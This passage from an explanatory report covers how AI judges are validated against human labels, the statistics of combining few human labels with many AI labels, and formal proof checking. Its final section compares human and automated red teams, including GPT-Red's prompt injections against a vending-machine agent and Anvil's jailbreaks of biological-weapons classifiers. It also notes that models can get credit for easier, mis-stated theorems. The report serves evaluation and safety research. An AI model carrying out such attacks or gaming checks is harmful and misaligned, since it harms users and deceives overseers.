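The results in law are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges then compared its reasoning with the court's. They scored how comprehensive its analysis was, from 1 to 5, for each of the four steps in the court's legal test.

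The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle several graders, and on a scale it counts a large gap as worse than a small one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On comprehensiveness, agreement was only 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the AI judges. But the judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because their scores follow a shared pattern that doesn't track human judgement.

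They also argue that the students agreed better than an alpha of 0.09 suggests, because their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time and alpha is low only because nearly all the scores were near the top of the scale. Bunched scores do lower alpha, but agreement within one point is a poor substitute. Two graders who ignored the text and each gave 5 to a random 80% of answers and 4 to the rest would always be within one point of each other, and would give exactly the same score 68% of the time. Their alpha would correctly be about 0, because their scores contain no information about the answers.

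The low alpha also changes what the judges' correlations mean. Suppose each student's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and treat 0.09 as the correlation between any two students. The best possible correlation with the average of three students, from a judge that always knew the true quality, would be:

√(3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09)) ≈ 0.48

A fourth student of the same kind would reach only about 0.14, and all three AI judges did better. This calculation is rough, because alpha isn't exactly a correlation and the study covered just 22 cases. Still, the weak correlations could come from noise in the students' scores as easily as from faults in the judges. The judges' higher agreement with each other could mean that they share a bias or that they apply the scale more consistently than the students did. On conciseness, however, the judges' alpha was only 0.08, compared with 0.11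 for the students.

The average of three people's grades is a useful standard when the graders mostly agree and their mistakes are independent. Here it probably supports only broad conclusions, such as which of three prompts produced the best legal analysis, on which the students and the judges agreed. To decide whether AI can grade legal reasoning, researchers would need a larger group of more experienced lawyers and probably narrower questions. Raina and colleagues mention a study of Greek bar exam answers in which AI judges matched experts only when given rubrics tied to passages that experts had marked.

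Correlations can be much higher in medicine. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), an AI judge and physicians scored clinical notes using the same rubrics, and the judge's scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.66 to 0.86 on one set of cases.

### Grading a day's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations in fields including law, nursing, finance and engineering. Professionals compared a model's work, such as a legal document, spreadsheet or design drawing, with a human expert's on tasks that take an average of seven hours. Each comparison took more than an hour.

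OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The scoring gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The professionals scored about 21 points above that baseline and the automated grader about 16, or about three-quarters as many.

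The automated grader was less accurate when judging work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it favoured work like its own. Such favouritism may not be a general problem, since Buckley and colleagues tested three judges, including GPT-5, on clinical answers and found no systematic favouritism. The grader also had no internet access and struggled with sounds other than speech, so Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks. They recommend human experts as the main graders and say the automated grader is not a full substitute.

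Newer tests require equally specialised work. *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an AI agent a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, and has it produce chart notes, insurance appeals, credit memos and audit papers from a mixed set of records. A rubric can list what such a document must contain, but listing every way a long document could be wrong is harder.

### Who writes the criteria

The evidence from medicine is good enough to let AI do most routine grading against written criteria, provided experts check a sample of its grades for each new task. The work of writing the criteria has shifted only partly to AI.

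In 2025, AI help with rubrics could make grading much less accurate. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite rubrics to be clearer and more detailed. This made little difference on essays and biology, but on harmful requests it raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%. Having a model break the rubric into smaller criteria instead raised it to 23.5%.

A year later, GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria for Hisada and colleagues, using web search and citing sources. Specialists rewrote only 4.4% of them from scratch. However, the model started from physicians' criteria, and doctors may accept a plausible draft without asking what is missing. GPT-5.5 mostly added detail. Unlike the model, the specialists also changed point values to reflect medical priorities, split criteria that combined two requirements, and deleted redundant or inappropriate ones. In five cases, GPT-5.5 produced a criterion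 that looked Japanese but still relied on foreign assumptions. One, for example, named a local institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

Physicians make mistakes in rubrics too. More than a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for giving desirable first-aid advice. In another pair, one criterion awarded seven points for stopping a medication and the other deducted ten for it. A judge that applied these criteria accurately would produce the wrong score. The same happens when a sound criterion is used in a country it doesn't fit. A simple translation of one chest-pain case required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met that criterion, but 48 did when it required the Japanese number instead.

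A rubric can reward the wrong thing even if it contains no errors. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult cases that usually run to about 1,080, then used PrecepTron to grade its answers. A common rubric gives full marks if the right diagnosis is anywhere among the ten suggested, and GPT-5 managed this in 42% of cases. Its first suggestion was right in 12%. The researchers suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses more than clinical reasoning. They could run this experiment only because AI had made grading cheap, but people still had to question whether the scores were meaningful.

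The criteria don't settle every answer. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left out something important, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. In one of the court cases, about photocopies sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 missed that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of copies for hidden messages, a practical point that mattered to the judges in Strasbourg. A lawyer could add that point to the rubric only after somebody had noticed it.

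AI may soon do more of the work on rubrics, since models are getting better at tasks like finding contradictions and missing cases. People will probably keep setting the point values for longer, because those depend partly on values. For example, more medical knowledge would not settle how many points an answer should lose for frightening a patient unnecessarily.

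## What statistics proves about replacing human labels

A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still give a model a badly wrong score if most of its mistakes are in the same direction. Suppose a judge passes 96% of correct answers and catches only 25% of wrong ones, which are roughly the rates *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reported for the Singapore judges of programming feedback. If a model gets 60 of every 100 answers right, the judge passes 57.6 of those and 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 87.6%. A model that gets 80 right scores 91.8%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a difference of about 4 points in the judge's scores.

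Collecting more AI verdicts only makes the wrong score look more certain. With a million verdicts, the usual margin of error on the 87.6% would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the true figure is 60%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports the same problem in comparisons of machine translation systems using an AI judge called GEMBA. GEMBA's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 30% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time.

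### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's two rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true score. The measured score has two parts, the right answers that the judge passes and the wrong ones that it fails to catch:

measured score = pass rate × true score + (1 − catch rate) × (1 − true score)

Solving for the true score gives:

true score = (measured score + catch rate − 1) / (pass rate + catch rate − 1)

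For the lenient judge, the corrected score is (measured score − 0.75) / 0.21, which turns 87.6% back into 60% and 91.8% back into 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is a standard way to adjust for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies any sampling error by 4.8. A score based on 1,000 AI verdicts has a margin of error of about 2 points, which becomes almost 10 after the correction. That is easy to fix by collecting more verdicts. Measuring the judge's two rates is harder because it takes human labels. If the catch rate is really 25% but the developer estimates it at 30%, the first model's corrected score comes out at 68%, while an estimate of 20% gives 47.5%. Measuring the catch rate to within 5 points takes about 300 answers that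 people have already identified as wrong.

For this judge, the correction is a poor use of human labels. If a developer has people grade 200 random answers and averages the results, the margin of error is about 7 points. Using the same 200 labels to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its verdicts gives a margin of about 21 points, even with unlimited AI verdicts.

Better judges can reverse this result. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' condition requires it to be at least 85% accurate for the corrected judge to beat plain human labelling. That minimum applies when the model being evaluated is right half the time, and it is higher otherwise. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier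 test, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### A few human labels and many AI labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Suppose an AI judge grades 100,000 answers and passes 87.6% of them, and people grade a random 200. Of those 200, the judge passes 175 and the people pass 121, so the judge passes 54 too many, or 27 percentage points. Subtracting 27 from 87.6 gives an estimated pass rate of 60.6%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the random sample measures the judge's net bias directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and found that intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application.

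The plain version can still be wasteful. With the lenient judge, the gap between AI and human verdicts varies slightly more than the human verdicts do, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A later refinement solves this by giving the AI labels a weight, w:

estimate = human average in the sample + w × (AI average overall − AI average in the sample)

A useless AI judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the ordinary average of the human labels. With the best weight and unlimited AI labels, the number of human labels needed falls to 1 − r² of what it would be without them, where r is the correlation between AI and human labels. This is because the AI labels can predict a share r² of the variation in human labels, so the human sample only has to account for the rest.

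| Correlation (r) | Human labels still needed | To replace 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (the lenient judge, on the 60% model) | 90% | 903 |
| 0.70 | 51% | 510 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 190 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 98 |

The savings are small until the correlation is high. A correlation of 0.7 sounds respectable, but it only halves the human work.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the 1978 correction in large samples. For yes/no labels, it shows that no method beats the weighted version without further assumptions. For example, to match the precision of 200 human labels alone on the 60% model, a developer using the lenient judge would need about 1,850 labels with the 1978 correction, 207 with plain prediction-powered inference and 181 with the weighted version.

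The method also worked on Gao and colleagues' six translation datasets. Combining GEMBA's scores with human ones brought the intervals back to about 95% coverage and made them narrower than intervals from human scores alone. When two systems are compared, the AI scores' usefulness depends on how well the differences between the systems' AI scores correlate with the differences between their human scores. A judge that can tell easy questions from hard ones may still be little help in telling two similar systems apart.

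*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human reviews a study still needs when the number of AI ratings is limited. Suppose a study would need 200 human reviews without AI ratings, and r² is 0.70. With 2,000 AI ratings, it needs 65 human reviews, close to the minimum of 60 it would need with unlimited AI ratings. If it has 100 human reviews, it needs only 400 AI ratings.

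Such a plan depends on a pilot study to estimate r². If the pilot estimates 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, those 65 reviews and 2,000 ratings are worth about 125 human reviews instead of 200. The developer also can't rely on a figure from elsewhere. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which examined a fixed pool of judges on three language datasets, warns that its results are not general rates for replacing people.

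### Reusing old labels

Plain prediction-powered inference fails under the cheapest plan, which is to label one model's answers and reuse those labels for every later model. The lenient judge scored the model that was right 60% of the time 27.6 points too high. Subtracting 27.6 from the better model's score of 91.8% gives 64%, but that model was right 80% of the time. The 1978 correction gives exactly 80%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its lower precision.

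But the correction only works if the judge's pass and catch rates are the same for both models. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which the judge could catch less often. If the catch rate falls from 25% to 15%, the new model's corrected score is about 90%, and the developer can't detect the error without new human labels. Jain and colleagues call stable rates a strong assumption, but they relied on that assumption successfully for programming feedback. With human labels for five models, they estimated the quality of others to within 1.2 points. However, the six models with human labels were each right between 86% and 96% of the time, so this didn't test a large jump in ability.

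*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a more cautious method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. Any method that reuses old labels still needs some assumption about how the judge will score the new model's outputs, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to buy some new labels for each new model.

### The factor-of-two limit

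Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when an AI judge is no better than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds no matter how many AI labels the developer collects or how the developer combines them.

The result assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the human label is always correct. It also assumes that the developer labels a random sample of the new model's answers and wants an estimate that is right on average, whatever pattern the judge's errors follow. The last assumption is that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model.

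Dorner and colleagues first show that no method meeting these conditions beats weighted prediction-powered inference. It remains to prove that r² cannot exceed one half, and their shorter proof goes like this:

1. Replace each verdict with the probability it implies. If 90% of the answers that the judge passes are right, mark each of them 0.9. Call this number R. The replacement never lowers the correlation with the human labels.
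2. An answer marked R is right with probability R, so the average squared error of the mark is R(1 − R). If the model is right with probability b, the human labels have a variance of b(1 − b). The share of variation that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore 1 − r² = average of R(1 − R) / b(1 − b).
3. Now imagine a judge that passes each answer at random with probability R. It is wrong 2R(1 − R) of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the real judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so does this imaginary one. The average of R(1 − R) is then at least (1 − b)/2.
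4. Dividing by b(1 − b) gives 1 − r² ≥ 1/(2b). Since b is at most 1, the developer still needs at least half of the human labels.

The last step gives a tighter limit for most models. If the model is right 80% of the time, the developer needs at least 62.5% of the human labels, and if it is right 60% of the time, at least 83%. The developer can do without close to half of the labels only if both the model and the judge are nearly perfect.

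A judge with 95% accuracy can be of little help when the model it grades is equally accurate. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge makes five mistakes. At best, the judge catches all five wrong answers and wrongly rejects five good ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and people have to find out which half. A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as models improve. A judge that is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers saves 64% of the human labels for a model that is right half the time, but only 25% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

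The worst case is a new model that correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. On two-option questions, a judge that marks answers against its own would mark every mistake the new model makes as correct, because the judge makes the same mistake. The judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 11%. Without human labels, it would rank a group of such models in reverse order of accuracy, since each improvement moves a model further from the judge's own answers.

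Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The savings factor stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped slightly. All of these models are now old, but the theorem still applies to newer ones because it only concerns the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model being judged.

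The factor-of-two limit matters less if the developer only wants a rough score, because the number of human labels needed depends on the precision required and hardly at all on how many answers the model produces. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a margin of 5 points takes about 246 human labels, or 154 with the best judge the theorem allows. AI could grade millions of other answers, so people would do a tiny share of the grading. But a margin of 1 point takes about 6,100 human labels, or 3,800 with that judge. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so developers comparing them may still need thousands of human labels.

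### A stronger judge, or an easier job

The limit loosens if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many can reduce it by a factor of up to 20. The actual saving may be much smaller. A company testing a small, cheap model can use a leading model as its judge. Price is rarely an obstacle. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a leading model picked out all of the top items in a ranking task for about $0.42. But the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

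That developer can still avoid the limit if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number can be hard, but multiplying them to check is easy. A judge may then be almost always right about the work of a model that often fails. An answer key or a good rubric helps in a similar way, though people usually did the hard part beforehand.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it, as the judges of programming feedback showed. A legal memo may look excellent but omit the case that decides the matter, and a checker would have to repeat the search to notice. Relying on checking being easier works best when the answer contains the evidence needed to confirm it. The answers to many oversight questions, such as whether an agent has hidden something, do not contain that evidence.

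Choosing which answers people grade helps only modestly. Kim calculates that concentrating human reviews where the judge is least reliable saves up to 13% of the reviews when the judge's reliability differs greatly between two types of item, and barely 2% when the difference is moderate. Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and found that the factor exceeded two in only six of them, even when Claude judged GPT-4, the weaker model.

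The assumption that human labels are correct matters most in the long run. Suppose people mislabel 10% of answers at random and the judge makes no mistakes. If half the answers are right, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is only 0.8, so the formula implies that the developer still needs 36% of the human labels, when in fact it needs none. If 80% of the answers are right, the human labels will average 74%, and the correction will lower the judge's accurate score to match.

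Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to human graders too. If the new model is more accurate than a group of crowd workers, the workers' labels are worth little compared with expert labels.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof is the extreme case of easy checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a precise programming language, and a small program checks every step. If the check succeeds, the proof is correct, even if no person has read it. We don't need a sample of human grades, because the program reliably determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

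Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written in Lean, lists the ways the two can differ. Missing brackets can change the meaning of an expression. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and subtraction never goes below it, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The translator may leave out a condition or confuse "for every" with "there exists". Sometimes the translation is faithful but the published problem contains a typo or a mathematical error, which comparing the two would not reveal.

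Some of these errors make a problem easier. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found statements in a popular benchmark that added a helpful assumption or asked for a proof about non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. A model can prove the easier version, pass the check and get credit for the original theorem without proving it. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

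AI can help check statements but has missed serious errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalise part of statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-checking before a person caught them by constructing counterexamples. The agent had at least shown signs of trouble with these statements, as it kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one would give no such warning. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every target statement before an agent tries to prove it.

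Developers are already automating part of this review. *Magenta* (2026) uses a DeepSeek model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the original question and the proposed answer, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests how well models do this. Such a judge has a pass rate and a catch rate like any other, so people have to label some statements to find out how far to trust it. Labeling statements is far less work than grading proofs, because a theorem that takes a few lines to state may have a proof thousands of lines long. Once people have confirmed the statement and the definitions behind it, the computer can check any number of proofs against it.

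## Contests between human and automated red teams

An attack is often easier to score than an essay. When a tester tries to make an AI agent send out a private file, the attack succeeds if the file leaves the system. Researchers can therefore show that an automated attacker is better than people if it succeeds where they fail, whereas studies of AI judges can usually show only that a judge agrees with people.

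Most of the contests involve jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's. People did better in the early contests and results were mixed through 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 automated attackers were winning by wide margins.

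### How the lead changed hands

Scale AI, which sells AI training data, found in 2024 that human testers could break models whose defences had stopped most automated attacks of the time.

The first large set of results in favour of automation came in April 2025 from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attacks were about five times faster than automated ones.

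Crucible's users chose their own method, so the gap may reflect differences between the users. Suppose skilled users solve 75% of the challenges they try and everyone else solves 45%, whichever method they use. If skilled users account for 80% of the automated efforts and 10% of the manual ones, the success rates would be 69% for automated efforts and 48% for manual ones, almost exactly what Mulla and colleagues found, even if automation made no difference. The automated attacks were also largely the work of people who had written or set up the software, so Crucible mostly compared people who used tools with people who didn't.

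Later in 2025, the best people were still ahead of automated systems. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, which it had entered in hacking competitions, "lagged behind the best human teams at the toughest challenges". In October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that human testers had found failures that automated testing missed.

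*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, published in December by Lin, Jones and colleagues, reports a contest on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals competed against six existing AI agents and a new one called ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid, which implies about two false alarms. It raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with programs that require a graphical interface. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

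The target was an ordinary computer network, so ARTEMIS provides little direct evidence about attacks on AI models. But it shows how much an AI agent's performance depends on the software around the model. Most of the professionals beat the existing agents, so a company that had tested only those agents would have concluded that AI was well behind. Humans may have won some of the earlier contests because the software around the models was weak.

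### GPT-Red

OpenAI had already trained an automated attacker to test Atlas, its web browser. The company said the attacker could discover new, realistic prompt injections from start to finish, while most earlier automated tools had found only simple failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced a much stronger successor.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and its opponents learned by competing with each other:

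1. OpenAI built a large set of simulated scenarios. Each one specified what the attacker could control, such as the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red made an attack, observed the response and tried again.
3. It earned a reward whenever it caused a valid failure. The defenders, a varied group of language models, earned theirs by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
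4. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

The defender has to finish the task, because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI recreated a public prompt injection contest internally. NIST, the American standards agency, had worked on the original with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In that contest, 464 people made more than 240,000 attempts in three weeks. In OpenAI's version, human red-teamers and GPT-Red separately attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios specified in advance and excluded from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

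OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part in this comparison, how long they worked or how many attempts each side made. That makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, because an attacker who keeps trying will succeed in more scenarios. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the people and GPT-Red were equally skilled and all the scenarios were equally hard. If the people's attempts succeeded in 13% of scenarios, 13 times as many attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.87¹³, or about 84%. So more attempts alone could explain the whole result.

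It probably doesn't, since real scenarios differ in difficulty and people would need far more than 13 times the effort to succeed on the hard ones. This may not matter to a developer, because GPT-Red can make extra attempts much more cheaply than people can. The missing figures matter more to someone who wants to know whether a large and determined group of people could do what GPT-Red did.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the people succeeded in any scenarios where GPT-Red failed. The combined success rate could be anywhere from 84%, if they succeeded only where GPT-Red did too, to 97%, if they succeeded only where it failed. A company deciding whether to keep its human testers needs that combined rate, which can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

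GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent, after practising on a simulated copy. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. In ten further scenarios that involved stealing data from a coding agent, it beat GPT-5.5 prompted to act as an attacker. Its special training therefore seems to have given it an advantage beyond the underlying model's general ability.

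OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails against about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections, but a low failure rate is to be expected against the attacker it was trained on. OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on it as the best production model of four months earlier. An attacker that uses different methods, whether a person or another company's model, would be a better test still.

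In the announcement, OpenAI calls human red-teaming critical and says it will continue it, along with testing by outside organisations, but doesn't reserve any particular kind of test for people. GPT-Red's published results all concern attacks with a definite goal, mostly prompt injections, so they give OpenAI no reason to stop using people for other tests, such as those for bad medical advice or unhealthy emotional dependence.

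### Anthropic's 24 comparisons

In February 2026, Anthropic set a public target of having an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws, had hundreds of participants. The method had to work against Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the target by 1 January 2027.

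Anthropic counted the goal as met on 6 October 2026 and announced the result on 19 October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company had taken eight questions from bounties it ran between April and September and tested them against three generations of classifier. For each of the 24 combinations, it compared its automated system's best jailbreak with the best that any person had submitted. The automated system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

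The 24 comparisons are not independent, since each question appears three times and a jailbreak that works on one classifier may work on the next. Counting them as eight, one per question, is safer. Even then, if people and the system were equally good, the system would have only a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

In November, Anthropic published more about the system, which it calls Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, summarises the technical post. Anvil runs many copies of Claude at once, each working on its own and adjusting its attacks in response to the target. Anthropic tested it against people in three areas:

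| Area | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons questions (24 comparisons) | Won none, tied 1 | Won 23, tied 1 |
| Cyberattack tasks (24 combinations of task and model) | Tried 22, claimed 11, of which 2 met Anthropic's definition | Succeeded in all 24, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | First serious leak after about 102,200 requests | First serious leak after 435 requests |

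The human results on biology were weak. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and milder ones for three others. Where people had found nothing, Anvil could win with any jailbreak. Anthropic's result therefore partly reflects how hard the classifiers had become for people to beat in the time they were willing to give, and Anvil didn't have to be exceptionally good at finding jailbreaks to achieve it.

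The comparison on hidden reasoning also needs care, because the human experts must have used software of their own. They sent those 102,200 requests in just over 27 hours, or about one a second, which is too fast to type by hand. Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests, but it adapted each one, while the experts sent theirs in bulk. The worst leaks that each side found were about equally serious.

Anvil also outperformed Anthropic's previous automated system, completing 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks on a similar budget, compared with 75 for the older system. Anvil's success rate generally rises with the ability of the Claude model that runs it, so Anthropic can expect a better attacker with each new model without recruiting better testers.

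A human team would also struggle to repeat exactly the same test every time a developer changes a safeguard, because people learn, get bored and leave. Anthropic put together 79 Anvil sessions that it can rerun in about three hours, which gives engineers a quick measure of whether a change has helped. Anvil needed 2,631 requests to reach a serious leak in half its sessions against an early version of the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, and 9,003 against the current version.

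### When people find nothing

Developers often cite the hours that testers spent without breaking a safeguard as evidence that it works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper on an improved set of classifiers, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Based on this result, the paper describes the protection against universal jailbreaks as strong.

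Anvil's results weaken the evidence for safeguards that comes from human experts failing to break them. Two outside expert teams spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anvil then broke through on all 24 cyberattack combinations, most of which the experts had tried and failed to break. The two results are compatible because a universal jailbreak has to work across many tasks, while Anvil could attack each task separately. But a reader who saw only the experts' result would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

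The same caution applies to the 1,700 hours of human red teaming. Anvil faced different classifiers under a different standard, so it hasn't refuted the earlier claim. A long human search that finds nothing still shows that the safeguard will stop people with similar skills, tools and patience. But it no longer provides much evidence about whether the safeguard will stop an attacker with unrestricted use of a strong model.

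### Time, pay and access

None of these contests gave the two sides equal resources. The 430 hours in Anthropic's bounty come to about 60 hours a week, or one and a half full-time workers, spread over eight hard questions. Bounties also usually pay only for success. A tester who expects to spend weeks on a question and earn nothing may reasonably decide not to try, and more testers will decide this as safeguards improve.

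Elapsed time isn't a fair measure either. Twenty copies of a model running for 48 hours do 960 hours of work, more than twice what the bounty hunters put in. It would be fairer to compare the two sides at equal spending, as in the ARTEMIS study, which reported hourly costs for both. AI would probably still win most contests like these, but by less than comparing days with months suggests.

Anvil may also have had more information than the bounty hunters. 智东西 mentions that Anthropic's older system lacked tools for examining the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. A bounty hunter may see only that the safeguard has blocked a request. If the bounty hunters couldn't see the scores, part of Anvil's advantage came from working inside the company. Its results would still be useful to Anthropic, which wants to find flaws by any means, but the contest would be a poor measure of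 how much AI helps an outside attacker.

People with better access have also done better. In 2025, Anthropic gave government testers from the United States and Britain several early versions of its classifiers, and they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. A contest between Anvil and teams like these, with the same access and a few months to work, would be a harder test than the bounty. Anthropic set the goal because it might one day face state-backed groups with large teams, which have far more resources than one and a half full-time workers.

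In *AI Red-Teaming Design* (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues that software tools can hinder a red team as well as help it. It recommends that designers choose tools to fit their testers and their threat model, meaning their account of who might attack and how. The advice about testers has dated quickly because it suits software that a person operates, whereas GPT-Red and Anvil choose and revise their own attacks.

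The warning that tools can hinder has held up better. When Anthropic kept the normal safeguards on for the model that runs Anvil, the safeguards blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outside tester with ordinary paid access to a leading model would presumably have the same problem. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked a GPT model to repair the safety training of a small open model and left out all biological and medical questions to avoid setting off safeguards.

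The developers that own the leading models can automate red-teaming well before independent testers can. Outside testers will have to rely on people, weaker open models or special permission from the company they are checking. Better AI won't solve this problem unless developers also grant them access.

### Attacks that only people found

Anthropic also compared the variety of human and Anvil attacks on its biology classifiers. Its researchers sampled the records of both, and Claude sorted the attacks into 54 strategies. Thirty appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and six only in Anvil's.

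Anvil was the stronger attacker overall but used a narrower range of strategies, 36 of the 54 compared with 48 for people. It scored higher than people on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

These counts also allow a rough guess at how much both sides missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one side's chance of finding a strategy didn't depend on whether the other side had found it, the number that both missed would be:

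(18 × 6) / 30 = 3.6

That would put the total at about 58 strategies. The true number is probably higher, because people and Claude will tend to find the same obvious strategies and miss the same obscure ones. Claude also learned from human writing, and researchers can give Anvil known strategies to start from, so some of the 30 shared strategies may have originally come from people.

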